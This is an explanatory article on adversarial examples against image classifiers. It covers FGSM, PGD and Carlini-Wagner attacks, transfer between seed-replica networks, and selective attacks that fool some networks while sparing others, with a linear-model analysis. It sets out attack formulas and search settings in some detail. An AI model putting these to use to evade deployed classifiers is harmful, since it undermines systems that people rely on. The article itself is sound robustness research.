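# Selective Adversarial Examples and Shared Weaknesses Across Neural Networks

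## What is an adversarial example, and what does it mean for networks to share one?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a neural network misclassifies it, although its true class has not changed. In the usual case, an attacker changes a photograph's pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice, and a network that had labelled the picture correctly now labels it, for example, an ostrich. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) first described the effect in image classifiers, including the ostrich example, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), classes it among "evasion attacks", which change a trained network's inputs, not its training.

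The 2013 paper also reported that an image altered to fool one network sometimes fooled another that the researchers had trained separately. That suggests networks share weaknesses that come from the data or the task rather than from the accidents of one training run. Later experimenters made images that each fool some networks but are still classified correctly by nearly identical networks, which suggests the opposite. Whether these results conflict depends on how each group made its images, how large a change it allowed, and what it counted as a failure.

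### The classifier and its gradient

An image classifier takes a list of numbers $x$, the pixel values, and returns a probability for each class. Its last layer first produces one raw score per class, the logit $Z(x)_i$. The softmax function then turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$F(x)_i = \frac{e^{Z(x)_i}}{\sum_j e^{Z(x)_j}}$$

The predicted label $C(x)$ is the class with the highest probability. The loss $J(\theta, x, y)$ measures how badly a network with weights $\theta$ does on an input $x$ whose correct label is $y$. The usual choice is cross-entropy, $-\log F(x)_y$, which is near zero when the correct class has probability near one and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

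Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights and changes the weights to lower the loss. An attacker who wants to raise the loss keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the input, $\nabla_x J$. It has one number per pixel value, giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that value increased.

### How large is a small change?

The network receives $x + \delta$, where $\delta$ is the perturbation. Two norms are common measures of its size. The $L_2$ norm is ordinary distance, $\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$. The $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single value, $\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$.

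Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers often divide by 255 to get a range from 0 to 1. An $L_\infty$ limit of 8/255 lets each red, green and blue value change by at most 8 levels, about 3% of the range. A picture in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. Changing all of them by the full 8/255 gives an $L_2$ norm of about 1.74. Changing one grey-scale pixel from black to white gives a value of 1 in both norms. So an $L_\infty$ limit allows a faint change everywhere, while an $L_2$ limit also allows a strong change in a few places. Neither norm perfectly measures what people notice.

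### Three attack algorithms

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It treats the loss near $x$ as a straight-line function, $J(x+\delta) \approx J(x) + \delta \cdot \nabla_x J$. If no value may move by more than $\epsilon$, that expression is largest when every value moves the full $\epsilon$ in the direction of its own gradient:

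$$\delta = \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$$

One gradient and one step are enough because the small effects of changing each input add up. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and an average weight of size $m$, this perturbation shifts the output by $\epsilon m n$. With 3,072 inputs and $\epsilon$ = 8/255, the shift is about 96 times the size of the average weight. Goodfellow and colleagues used a much larger $\epsilon$ of 0.25 on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. A shallow softmax classifier misclassified 99.9% of the images, and a deeper "maxout" network misclassified 89.4%.

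Deep networks are only roughly linear, so one big step can miss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several small ones. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, start it from a random point within the size limit and then repeat

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x^t, y))\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and the projection $\Pi$ brings the result back inside the limit. For an $L_\infty$ limit, the projection clips each value to within $\epsilon$ of where it began. For CIFAR-10 they trained against seven steps of 2 levels each with a limit of 8, so without the projection a value could move by as much as 14. The extra steps make the attack stronger. A network they had trained on perturbed images to make it more robust kept 56.1% accuracy against FGSM but 45.8% against a 20-step PGD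 attack.

FGSM and PGD as written are untargeted attacks, which succeed if the network predicts any wrong label. A targeted attack succeeds only if the network predicts one chosen wrong label $t$. Either method can be made targeted by replacing $y$ with $t$ and stepping in the direction that lowers the loss.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, turned the problem round. FGSM and PGD fix a size limit and do as much damage as they can within it, whereas the Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that produces label $t$. In its $L_2$ form it minimises

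$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\right)$$

The term $f$ is the strongest rival class's lead over $t$. With $\kappa = 0$, it reaches zero as soon as $t$ draws level, and from then on only the size of the change matters. With a larger $\kappa$, $f$ keeps falling until $t$ leads by that margin. The constant $c$ sets how much weight $f$ gets relative to the size of the change. If $c$ is too small, the image stays at its starting point, and if it is too large, the search overshoots the nearest solution, so the attacker finds the smallest workable $c$ by binary search. To keep pixel values valid, Carlini and Wagner write the altered image as $\frac{1}{2}(\tanh(w)+1)$, which always lies between 0 and 1, and optimise over $w$.

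This difference in aim strongly affects whether networks share an example. A smallest-change example with $\kappa = 0$ sits just past the boundary between two classes in one network, so another network with a slightly different boundary may well still classify it correctly. An attack that uses its whole allowance moves the example further past the boundary, as does a high $\kappa$, which Carlini and Wagner used to transfer examples from an ordinary network to a defended one.

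### Transfer, and what the attacker knows

An adversarial example transfers when it was made for one network and also fools another. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) defines the transfer rate as the share of examples fooling the first network that also fool the second. This rate depends heavily on whether the second network must give the same wrong label or any wrong label, so a reported rate means little unless the reader knows which criterion was used.

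Attackers differ in what they know about the network. A white-box attacker has its weights and can compute its gradients. A grey-box attacker knows how the owner trained the network but lacks the weights. The natural approach is to train a stand-in, called a shadow network, and attack that, hoping the resulting adversarial examples also fool the original. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and read the outputs. Mądry and colleagues call an attack from an independently trained copy "black-box", but in the sense used here, anyone able to train such a copy is a grey-box attacker.

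### What a random seed changes

Training the same architecture twice on the same data with the same procedure produces two different networks, because training uses random numbers. The seed is the starting value for the random number generator, and networks that differ only in their seed are called seed replicas. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (Summers and Dinneen, 2021) lists what the random numbers determine: the initial weights, the order of the training examples, the random crops and flips used for data augmentation, and the units that techniques such as dropout switch off during training. Low-level software on the graphics card adds small numerical differences that the seed does not control.

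Authors often describe seed replicas as differing in "initialisation", but this is often imprecise. Kurakin and colleagues label two copies of Inception v3 as having different random initialisations, but mention elsewhere that the order of the training examples also differed. In *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025), the "random seed" covers initial weights and data order in one experiment and initial weights alone in the others. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (Katzir and Elovici, 2021) is stricter, describing 102 networks that differ only in their initial weights.

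This looseness may not matter much for behaviour on ordinary inputs. Summers and Dinneen gave each source of randomness its own seed and varied one at a time, training 100 small networks on CIFAR-10 for each source. Pairs of networks disagreed on 10.7% of test images when only the initial weights varied, on 10.6% when only the data order varied, and on 10.7% when everything varied. Changing a single initial weight by the smallest amount the computer can represent had nearly the same effect, because training is unstable and magnifies almost any difference. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, replicated the result but found that it depends on the length of training. Jordan also notes that earlier studies contradict one another on whether initial weights or data order matters more.

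Newer work on other kinds of network gives similar results. In language-model training, *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a standard deviation in the final loss of 0.0076 when only the initial weights vary, 0.0072 when only the data order varies, and 0.0082 when both vary, though each figure comes from just five models. For an image generator, *The FID Lottery* (2026) reports that initial weights alone account for 67% of the full spread in image quality between runs, data order alone for 51%, and the noise injected at each training step for 77%, so the three effects overlap heavily.

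All these measurements concern unperturbed inputs or overall quality. It is reasonable to guess that adversarial weaknesses behave the same way, but these measurements don't show it. To attribute an effect to the initial weights in particular, an experiment has to hold the data order fixed.

### The first observations

Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest $L_2$ change to an input that would make a network give it a chosen label, much as Carlini and Wagner did later with better tools. They claimed that a "relatively large fraction" of the resulting examples also fool networks with different numbers of layers, regularisation or initial weights, and networks trained on entirely different data. Their tables cover most of these cases, but no comparison changes only the initial weights.

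In the cleanest test, the team split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves. They trained two networks on the first half, one with two hidden layers of 100 units each and one with hidden layers of 123 and 456 units. They trained a second 100-100 network on the other half. They then made adversarial examples for each network from the test images and fed them to the other two. They did this once with the smallest perturbation that worked, about 0.06 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, and once with the perturbation enlarged to 0.1.

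| Examples made for | Tested on | Error, smallest size | Error, enlarged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100-100, first half | 123-456, first half | 26.2% | 98% |
| 100-100, first half | 100-100, second half | 5.9% | 43% |
| 123-456, first half | 100-100, first half | 6.25% | 96% |
| 123-456, first half | 100-100, second half | 5.1% | 22% |
| 100-100, second half | 100-100, first half | 8.2% | 27% |
| 100-100, second half | 123-456, first half | 8.2% | 50% |
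| Random noise of equal size | all three networks | 2.2–2.6% | 2.6–2.8% |

At the smallest perturbation size, the sharing is real but modest, since the 5.9% error rate compares with about 2% on clean test images. Enlarging the perturbation by well under a factor of two makes far more examples transfer, while random noise of the same size has almost no effect. Transfer also depends on direction. Between the two networks trained on the first half, it is 26.2% one way and 6.25% the other. Any claim that two networks "share" adversarial examples therefore needs to specify a perturbation size and a direction.

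Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016), in *Are Accuracy and Robustness Correlated?*, tested minimal perturbations on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Of the FGSM examples made for one version of the GoogLeNet network, 14.2% fooled a version that another university had trained, and 12.9% of those made for the second version fooled the first. The highest rate they report between similar networks was 29%, from VGG-16 to VGG-19.

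Goodfellow and colleagues argue that networks share adversarial examples because these examples fill wide regions that overlap from one network to another. On their account, a perturbation's direction matters rather than its exact position, so any $\delta$ that points broadly along the gradient will work if it is long enough. The regions overlap because different networks learn similar functions from similar data, each resembling the linear classifier one would fit to that data. Szegedy and colleagues had earlier pictured adversarial examples as rare pockets, scattered as densely as the rational numbers among the reals. Goodfellow and colleagues objected that this picture leaves sharing unexplained, since nothing would make the pockets of separate networks fall in the same places.

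They tested this by making adversarial examples for a deep maxout network and giving them to a shallow softmax classifier, which is linear up to its final softmax. When both networks were wrong, the softmax classifier chose the maxout network's label 84.6% of the time. Random choice among the nine wrong digits would match 11% of the time. A radial basis function network, which responds only near particular points, still agreed with the maxout network 54.3% of the time. They did not claim that linearity explains every shared mistake.

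They also trained twelve maxout networks with different random seeds for the initial weights, dropout masks and selection of training batches, and combined them into one classifier. The combined classifier misclassified 91.1% of examples made against all twelve networks and 87.9% of those made against a single member. That looks like near-total sharing between networks trained with different seeds, but $\epsilon$ was again 0.25, about eight times the 8/255 now common for colour photographs.

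*Early Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks* (BenShmuel, 2022) later added evidence that fits the linear account, showing that the adversarial directions of two independently initialised networks begin to align within the first few training steps, before either network's accuracy has improved.

### Existence and transfer are separate questions

Suppose networks A and B both classify $x$ correctly as $y$. A selective example against A exists within size $\epsilon$ if some $\delta$ with $\|\delta\| \le \epsilon$ gives

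$$C_A(x+\delta) \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad C_B(x+\delta) = y$$

In a transfer experiment, the experimenter runs one particular attack on network A, ignoring network B, and measures only how often the resulting inputs also fool B.

Any example that fools A but not B is a selective example, even if nobody set out to make one. By that standard, more than nine in ten of the smallest perturbations that Szegedy and colleagues made for the first 100-100 network were selective, because they didn't fool its counterpart trained on the other half of the training data. A high transfer rate doesn't rule out selective examples, however, because ordinary attacks on A aren't designed to avoid fooling B.

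A single image can have many different adversarial examples. When Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD many times around the same image, the attack reached similar losses at widely separated points, and the perturbations were nearly perpendicular to one another. An ordinary attack returns only one of these. To find out whether another one leaves B correct, the attack's objective has to include B. *Do Deep Minds Think Alike?* (Khan, Yi and colleagues, 2020) did this with five networks trained to classify digits, which differed only in their random initial weights.

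## Can one perturbation give each of several networks its own chosen output?

Khan and colleagues asked whether an attacker can choose any label for each of several networks and then find one small change to an image that makes every network output its chosen label. This is a harder goal than fooling one network while sparing another. On their digit classifiers, they could nearly always find such a change. It is less clear what this shows about how similar the networks are, which depends mostly on how large the changes had to be.

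### The problem and the loss

Take $N$ trained classifiers and an image $x_0$ whose true label is $u_0$. The attacker assigns a label $u_i$ to each network $i$, which may be the true label or a wrong one, and looks for the smallest perturbation that satisfies every assignment at once:

$$\min_\delta \|\delta\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad C_i(x_0+\delta) = u_i \quad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, N$$

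Such a perturbation may not exist. Two identical networks give the same label to every input, so no perturbation of any size can make their labels differ. Khan and colleagues call it "a very strong assumption" that some input will satisfy any list of labels, and they test it experimentally.

Most of those experiments use a special case called selective fooling. The attacker picks one wrong label $u_a$, assigns it to $n$ of the $N$ networks, and assigns the true label to the rest. With four networks, there are $2^4 - 1 = 15$ ways to choose at least one to fool.

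A predicted label jumps from one class to another, so it has no useful gradient. The attack therefore works with the networks' probabilities. Write $F^{(i)}(x)$ for the ten probabilities that network $i$ returns, and $e_u$ for a list with a 1 in position $u$ and zeros elsewhere. The loss is

$$J(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left\| F^{(i)}(x) - e_{u_i} \right\|_2^2$$

Each network's term in the loss is 0 when it puts all its probability on its assigned label, and 2 when it puts all of it on one other label. Suppose network A's assigned label is 9 and network B's is 0. If A gives probability 0.6 to 9 and 0.4 to 0, its term is $0.4^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.32$. If B gives probability 0.9 to 0 and 0.1 to 9, its term is 0.02. Most of the remaining loss comes from A, so the next step mainly raises A's probability for 9. If that step also lowers B's probability for 0, B's term grows and later steps correct for it.

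$J$ has no term for the size of $\delta$. How small the final change is depends on the algorithm that minimises $J$.

### Five digit classifiers and two attacks

The five networks each had four convolutional layers, two fully connected layers of 200 units, and a softmax over the ten digits. Khan and colleagues trained each for ten passes through 55,000 MNIST images and report that all five reached at least 95% accuracy on 10,000 test images. They also report that the networks differed only in their random initial weights, but they don't say whether every network saw the training images in the same order.

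They adapted two standard attacks. The modified Carlini-Wagner attack replaces the original loss with $J$ and uses a confidence setting of 0.1, nine rounds of binary search and up to 10,000 iterations per search. The modified FGSM replaces the squared distance in $J$ with cross-entropy and takes up to 30 signed steps with $\epsilon$ = 0.075. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, fourteen such steps can turn a black pixel white, so the step limit hardly restricts the total change.

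Every test image was a handwritten 0. In the first experiment, the attacker had to make one network output a randomly chosen wrong label while a second network still classified the image correctly. The modified FGSM succeeded on all 25 images. The modified Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded on "a majority" and took longer to converge. One likely reason is that softmax probabilities barely change with small changes in the image when a network is nearly certain, so the squared-distance loss is almost flat. Cross-entropy still has a useful gradient when a network is confident in the wrong answer, and FGSM's signed step has the same length however small the gradient is.

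The second experiment used four networks, with 9 always as the wrong label. For each of the 25 images and each of the 15 subsets of networks, both attacks found an example that fooled every network in the subset and no others. An image that fools A but not B, C or D also fools A but not B, so for any given target label, the first experiment's two-network problem was easier. The Carlini-Wagner failures in that experiment probably came from the search, or from random labels that are harder to reach than 9, so they are poor evidence that no selective example existed.

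In the third experiment, each attacked network had its own randomly chosen wrong label as a target, while the protected networks had to keep outputting 0. The modified FGSM again succeeded for all 15 subsets. This experiment is much closer to the general problem, but it sampled only some of the 10,000 possible ways to assign one of ten digits to each of four networks.

### What happened to a network left out of the attack

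After the two-network experiment, Khan and colleagues tested the Carlini-Wagner examples on a third network not used in the search. It assigned the true label an average probability of 0.778, compared with 0.843 for examples from ordinary Carlini-Wagner attacks, which target one network and protect no others. They found this odd because they expected an attack that avoids fooling one non-target network to avoid fooling others too.

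The difference is small, and several things could produce it. The selective attack used a different loss from the ordinary one. It also had to meet an extra condition, which tends to require a larger perturbation, and larger perturbations are more likely to disturb any network. $J$ also has no term that penalizes disturbing networks outside the sum.

These average probabilities don't give a transfer rate, but they put an upper limit on it. A network that misclassifies an image gives the true label a probability of at most 0.5. The third network's average of 0.778 over the 25 selective images therefore allows at most 11 mistakes, and its average of 0.843 over the 25 ordinary ones allows at most 7. So most ordinary examples were already selective with respect to the third network, as one would expect from an attack that stops just past the boundary.

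In the four-network experiment, a fifth network's confidence in the true label fell as the attack fooled more of the four. An example that has to fool several replicas seems to rely more on what they have in common.

### Earlier attacks that spared a chosen network

Khan and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had studied such attacks in detail, but several groups had already published closely related ones. Khan's paper cites none of the related work described here.

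The oldest is a software-testing tool. *DeepXplore* (2017) searches for inputs on which several networks disagree, since a disagreement means that at least one of them is wrong. It starts from an image that all the networks put in class $c$, picks one network $j$ at random, and changes the image to increase

$$\sum_{k \neq j} F^{(k)}(x)_c - \lambda_1 F^{(j)}(x)_c$$

The first part keeps the other networks predicting $c$, the second pushes network $j$ away from that prediction, and $\lambda_1$ sets the balance between them. A further term rewards inputs that activate previously inactive neurons. This objective is already selective, but the changes were meant to imitate a camera's working conditions. The tool brightened or darkened the whole picture, or covered parts of it with rectangles, and did not minimize the size of the change.

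Hyun Kwon and co-workers brought the idea to adversarial examples. Their conference paper of late 2017, *Friend-safe adversarial examples in an evasion attack on a deep neural network*, proposed images that deceive an enemy's classifier on a battlefield while a friendly one still classifies them correctly. The journal version, *Friend-safe evasion attack* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2018), reports that every attack succeeded and that the friendly classifier made no mistakes, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Forcing the enemy into one particular wrong class took more distortion than accepting any wrong class (2.18 against 1.54 on MNIST, and 49.02 against 27.61 on CIFAR-10). Such a selective attack therefore existed more than two years before Khan and colleagues' work, and it had already worked on colour photographs.

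Earlier work had also made different networks give different wrong answers to the same input. *Multi-Targeted Adversarial Example in Evasion Attack on Deep Neural Network* (2018) describes a road sign that a person might read as "right turn", one network as "stop" and another as "left turn". The experiment used MNIST digits and had a 100% success rate. In 2019, Preetum Nakkiran also used a selective objective to make adversarial examples that do not transfer.

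Khan and colleagues generalized the problem to allow any mixture of true and wrong labels, and systematically tested every subset of four networks. Kwon's group wanted a usable attack, whereas Khan and colleagues used theirs to probe how closely networks from the same training procedure resemble each other.

### Why did fooling more networks take smaller changes?

Khan and colleagues measured the size of each change by adding up the absolute changes to all the pixels. On average, examples that fooled more of the four networks needed smaller changes. They also give the sizes for one illustrative image, including cases with only one or two networks:

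| Networks fooled | Networks protected | Size of change | Increase over fooling one network alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | None | 29.45 | – |
| One | One | 33.53 | 14% |
| One | Three | 37.96 | 29% |
| Two | Two | 41.15 | 40% |
| Three | One | 33.65 | 14% |
| Four | None | 31.02 | 5% |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the pixels of an average MNIST image add up to about 102. The attack's changes to the pixels add up to roughly 30% to 40% of that total.

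The trend surprised them because they had assumed that attacking several networks must take "strictly larger perturbations" than attacking one. There is a correct rule close to this, but it doesn't cover the comparison they made. Let $m(A, P)$ be the size of the smallest change that fools every network in set $A$, with a fixed wrong label, and leaves every network in set $P$ correct. For any further network $B$,

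$$m(A, P \cup \{B\}) \ge m(A, P) \qquad \text{and} \qquad m(A \cup \{B\}, P) \ge m(A, P)$$

Adding a requirement can never make the smallest successful perturbation smaller, because any perturbation that meets the longer list of requirements also meets the shorter one. The minimum size can stay the same, as it does when the smallest perturbation that fools network A already leaves network B correct and the added requirement is that B stay correct.

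The four-network experiment, however, always used four networks, so fooling one more meant protecting one fewer. That replaces the demand "B answers 0" with "B answers 9", and neither demand includes the other. Both $m(A, P \cup \{B\})$ and $m(A \cup \{B\}, P)$ are at least $m(A, P)$, but the rule doesn't determine which of the two is larger. Even with a perfect search, fooling all four could require a smaller or larger perturbation than fooling one and protecting three.

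The sizes in the table agree with the rule where it does apply. The perturbation size is 29.45 when one network is attacked alone, 33.53 when one protected network is added, and 37.96 when three are added. Fooling all four networks also takes a larger perturbation than fooling one. This agreement is only suggestive, because it comes from one image and the first row used the unmodified attack. The rule also holds only for the measure of size that the search minimises. The usual Carlini-Wagner attack minimises the $L_2$ norm, and an example with a smaller $L_2$ norm can have a larger sum of absolute changes.

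Khan and colleagues offer a different explanation. They suggest that their searches were far from optimal, and that having to leave some networks unaffected may have preserved more of the original image and so kept the changes smaller. The searches were surely imperfect, and the modified FGSM doesn't try to minimise the size of the change at all, but the trend can be explained without this. The second suggestion conflicts with the results. If protecting networks kept changes small, the examples with the most protected networks should have had the smallest changes, but on average they had the largest.

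A more natural reading is that much of what makes a 0 look like a 9 is the same for all the replicas, so a change that moves one of them towards 9 tends to move the others too. A perturbation that fools all four can use this tendency, but one that spares some of them needs further changes to counteract it in those networks. The next section quantifies this with a simple linear model.

### The same rule in other experiments

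One can also fix the size of the change and count how often the attack works. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *One-Pixel Adversarial Example that Is Safe for Friendly Deep Neural Networks*, altered only one pixel of a CIFAR-10 photograph. The friendly and enemy networks had the same 34-layer ResNet design and training settings, and scored 92.15% and 92.31% on unaltered images, so they probably differed only in their random seed, or nearly so. The researchers used an evolutionary search that kept a population of 400 candidate pixels and colours, combined them for 100 rounds, and retained those that best fooled the enemy network while keeping the friendly one correct.

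When the attacker had no friend to protect, changing one pixel fooled the enemy on 33.5% of images if any wrong label would do (untargeted) and on 15% if the attacker demanded a particular label (targeted). Protecting the friend lowered these rates, as the rule requires, to 26.0% and 13.5%, which are about three-quarters of the original untargeted rate and nine-tenths of the targeted one. With five pixels to change, the selective attack succeeded on 52.0% of images untargeted and 20.5% targeted.

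In one case, larger groups of networks showed the opposite trend to Khan and colleagues'. In *Attacking Model Sets with Adversarial Examples*, Megyeri, Hegedűs and Jelasity (2020) trained sets of eight networks that differed in how strongly training penalised large weights. At each step, their attack treats the networks' decision boundaries as flat and estimates one change towards fooling the attacked networks and another towards restoring the protected ones. It applies the larger change and repeats. They tried to fool each network while protecting the other seven, and also to force all eight into the same mistake.

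On CIFAR-10 the attack succeeded for all 4,335 test images that the eight networks had originally classified correctly. It failed only on a set of very small MNIST networks with ten hidden units, for between 0.2% and 3.5% of images. Fooling one network while sparing the other seven took a change hardly larger than an ordinary attack. On CIFAR-10, fooling all eight took a somewhat larger change than fooling only one, but Khan and colleagues found the opposite.

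The constraint argument is consistent with both results. It also helps explain the difference between them, because the eight networks were not equally robust: stronger penalties on large weights made some harder to fool. A change that fools all eight must be at least as large as the smallest one that fools the most robust network alone, and all eight must also give the same wrong label. Khan and colleagues used networks that were much more similar in robustness, and they chose the wrong label in advance in every case.

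In a second paper that year, *Adversarial Robustness of Model Sets*, Megyeri, Hegedűs and Jelasity stated almost the same general problem as Khan and colleagues, which is to find the smallest $L_2$ change that makes each network give its assigned label. Their tests used six publicly available ImageNet networks, three small ones of different designs and three versions of a design called DenseNet, and required every network to be wrong. The networks labelled one altered picture of a Gila monster as a bison, a balloon, a pole, an acorn, a washbasin and a custard apple.

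All the attacks succeeded, including some with labels chosen to conflict as much as possible. The six-network test used the 52 images that every network had classified correctly. Going from three networks to six required a larger change, as expected when the larger group keeps every existing requirement and adds more, but the average change stayed below 1% of the pixel range. The changes were smallest when every network was given the same wrong label, and larger when the labels were unrelated. This fits the idea that networks share some weaknesses, but the six networks had different architectures, so the results can't isolate the effect of changing only the random seed.

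### Do the networks "think alike"?

Khan and colleagues conclude that two nominally equivalent networks do not "think alike" at all, and that their classifiers may rely on very different features. Selective examples are weak evidence for this. Two non-parallel lines divide a plane into four regions, one for each combination of sides, however small the angle between them. An image has hundreds of dimensions, which leaves room for a few networks' decision boundaries to form a region for every combination of sides. A search with access to all the weights may therefore find every pattern of right and wrong answers, even among networks that differ only slightly.

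The sizes of the perturbations suggest that the networks are partly alike. If they were nearly identical, separating them should take a very large change. In the table, the perturbation that fools one network is about 14% larger when it must also protect one other network, and about 29% larger when it must protect three. These modest increases suggest substantial differences between the replicas. Yet a perturbation that turns 0 into 9 for all four networks is only about 5% larger than one that fools a single network, which would be hard to explain if the networks had nothing in common.

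A better test would vary how similar the networks are and measure how the difficulty changes. *DeepXplore* includes something like it. It compared a small digit classifier trained on 60,000 images with slightly altered versions, counting the search steps needed to find an input that separated each pair. The average was 257 steps when the training sets differed by 10,000 images, 504 when they differed by 1,000, and 616 when they differed by 100. When they differed by one image, the search found nothing within 1,000 steps. Changing the number of filters in each layer by one reduced the search to 70 steps. More similar networks were therefore harder to separate. But the search could only brighten or darken the whole image evenly, and an attacker who can change each pixel separately might well have succeeded where it failed.

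Khan and colleagues' evidence is limited in other ways. They report results for 25 images of one digit and say that other digits gave similar results, but they give no figures for those. Their minimum accuracy of 95% is also low for MNIST, where the three small networks in *DeepXplore* scored between 98.3% and 99.0%. Two networks with 95% accuracy could disagree on up to one in ten unaltered test images.

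MNIST may also make separation unusually easy. The edges of its images are almost always black, so training does little to determine how a network responds to those pixels. That response may depend largely on the network's random initial weights, which would make it easier for an attacker to steer each replica separately. This can't be the whole explanation, because the friend-safe attacks of Kwon and colleagues and the eight-network attacks of Megyeri and colleagues also worked on CIFAR-10, where the edges of the photographs vary as much as the middle. But neither experiment measured how the difficulty of separating two networks depends on how closely their gradients agree.

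## How can one network be fooled while a nearly identical one is not?

Two classifiers can agree on almost every image and still have decision boundaries that meet at a slight angle, so a perturbation can cross one boundary without crossing the other. An example with two linear classifiers shows how this works and how much larger the perturbation has to be to cross only one boundary. The numbers are invented and don't describe any trained network.

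### Two linear classifiers

Classifiers A and B give an input $x$ the scores $w_A \cdot x + b_A$ and $w_B \cdot x + b_B$. A positive score means the correct class and a negative score the wrong one. Both weight vectors have length 1, and their correlation, the cosine of the angle between them, is $w_A \cdot w_B = 0.8$, so the angle is about 37°. Both classifiers give this input a score of 1, which is also its distance to each boundary, or margin, because the weight vectors have length 1.

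The shortest way to fool A is to push against its weights, with $\delta = -t\,w_A$. After a push of length $t$, A's score is $1 - t$ and B's is $1 - 0.8t$. A's score reaches zero at length 1 and B's at $1/0.8 = 1.25$. A push longer than 1.25 fools both networks, but one between 1 and 1.25 fools only A, even though the attacker did nothing to protect B.

An attacker who wants to push further, or wants B to stay as confident as before, needs a different direction. To keep B's score fixed, the attacker subtracts from $w_A$ the part along $w_B$, which leaves $w_A - 0.8\,w_B$. This vector is perpendicular to $w_B$ and has length $\sqrt{1 - 0.64} = 0.6$. Each unit of movement against it lowers A's score by only 0.6, so fooling A takes a perturbation of length $1/0.6 = 1.67$, two-thirds longer than before. However, the perturbation stays selective no matter how far the attacker goes.

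For any positive correlation $\rho$, the straight push fools B at length $1/\rho$, and fooling A with B's score fixed takes $1/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$:

| Correlation | Angle | Straight push also fools B at | Length needed with B's score fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 82° | 7.14 | 1.01 |
| 0.50 | 60° | 2.00 | 1.15 |
| 0.80 | 37° | 1.25 | 1.67 |
| 0.90 | 26° | 1.11 | 2.29 |
| 0.99 | 8° | 1.01 | 7.09 |

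Full protection becomes expensive only when the two classifiers are almost the same.

Unequal margins make adversarial examples transfer more easily in one direction than the other. If B's margin is 0.7 instead of 1, a push against A's weights fools B at length 0.875, before it fools A at length 1. A push against B's weights fools B at 0.7 but A only at 1.25. The smallest example for A therefore transfers to B, but not the reverse. This may partly explain why Szegedy and colleagues found much more transfer in one direction than the other. A selective attack on A is still possible with a slight sideways correction, which increases the length needed from 1 to only about 1.01.

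### Four classifiers

Now take four classifiers, each with a margin of 1 and with a correlation of 0.8 between every pair. Let $W$ be the matrix whose rows are the four weight vectors, and let $c$ list the changes in score that the attacker wants: −1 for each classifier to be fooled and 0 for each one to be held fixed. The perturbation must satisfy $W\delta = c$. Many perturbations do, but any component perpendicular to all four weight vectors adds length without changing a score. The shortest solution is therefore a combination of the weight vectors:

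$$\delta = W^\top G^{-1} c, \qquad \|\delta\|^2 = c^\top G^{-1} c$$

Here $G = WW^\top$ is the matrix of correlations, with 1 on the diagonal and 0.8 everywhere else. With $I$ for the identity matrix and $J$ for a matrix of ones, $G = 0.2\,I + 0.8\,J$, and its inverse is $5\left(I - \tfrac{4}{17}J\right)$. If the attacker fools $k$ of the four, then $c^\top c = k$ and $c^\top J c = k^2$, so

$$\|\delta\|^2 = 5\left(k - \tfrac{4}{17}k^2\right)$$

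When $k$ = 1, 2, 3 and 4 of the classifiers are fooled and the rest are spared, the perturbation lengths are 1.96, 2.30, 2.10 and 1.08. Fooling all four takes a perturbation barely longer than fooling one without regard to the others. Sparing any of them takes a longer one, because it has to cancel the effect of the large component that the weight vectors share.

Holding a score completely fixed is a strict demand, since a protected classifier only needs a positive score to be correct. Replacing the zeros in $c$ with partial drops gives the lengths for weaker protection:

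| Fooled | Protected | Protected ones barely correct | They keep half their margin | They keep all of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.00 | 1.18 | 1.96 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.05 | 1.38 | 2.30 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.07 | 1.36 | 2.10 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.08 | 1.08 | 1.08 |

With the weakest protection, the perturbation gets slightly longer for each additional classifier fooled, but with full protection, fooling all four takes by far the shortest perturbation. This may help explain why Khan and colleagues found the opposite trend from Megyeri and colleagues. Khan's loss rewarded confident correct answers from the protected networks, while Megyeri's attack required only correct labels.

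In larger groups with the same correlation, fooling one classifier while holding all the others fixed never takes a perturbation longer than $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$, regardless of the group's size. Fooling half while holding the other half fixed takes a perturbation whose length grows roughly as the square root of the group's size.

### Why there is room for so many conditions

Each condition on a score is one equation, and the unknowns are the changes to the pixel values. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so four equations leave 780 dimensions in which the attacker can change the image without affecting any of the four scores. Real digit classifiers have ten logits each, so fixing every difference between logits takes nine equations per network, or 36 for four networks, which is still far below 784.

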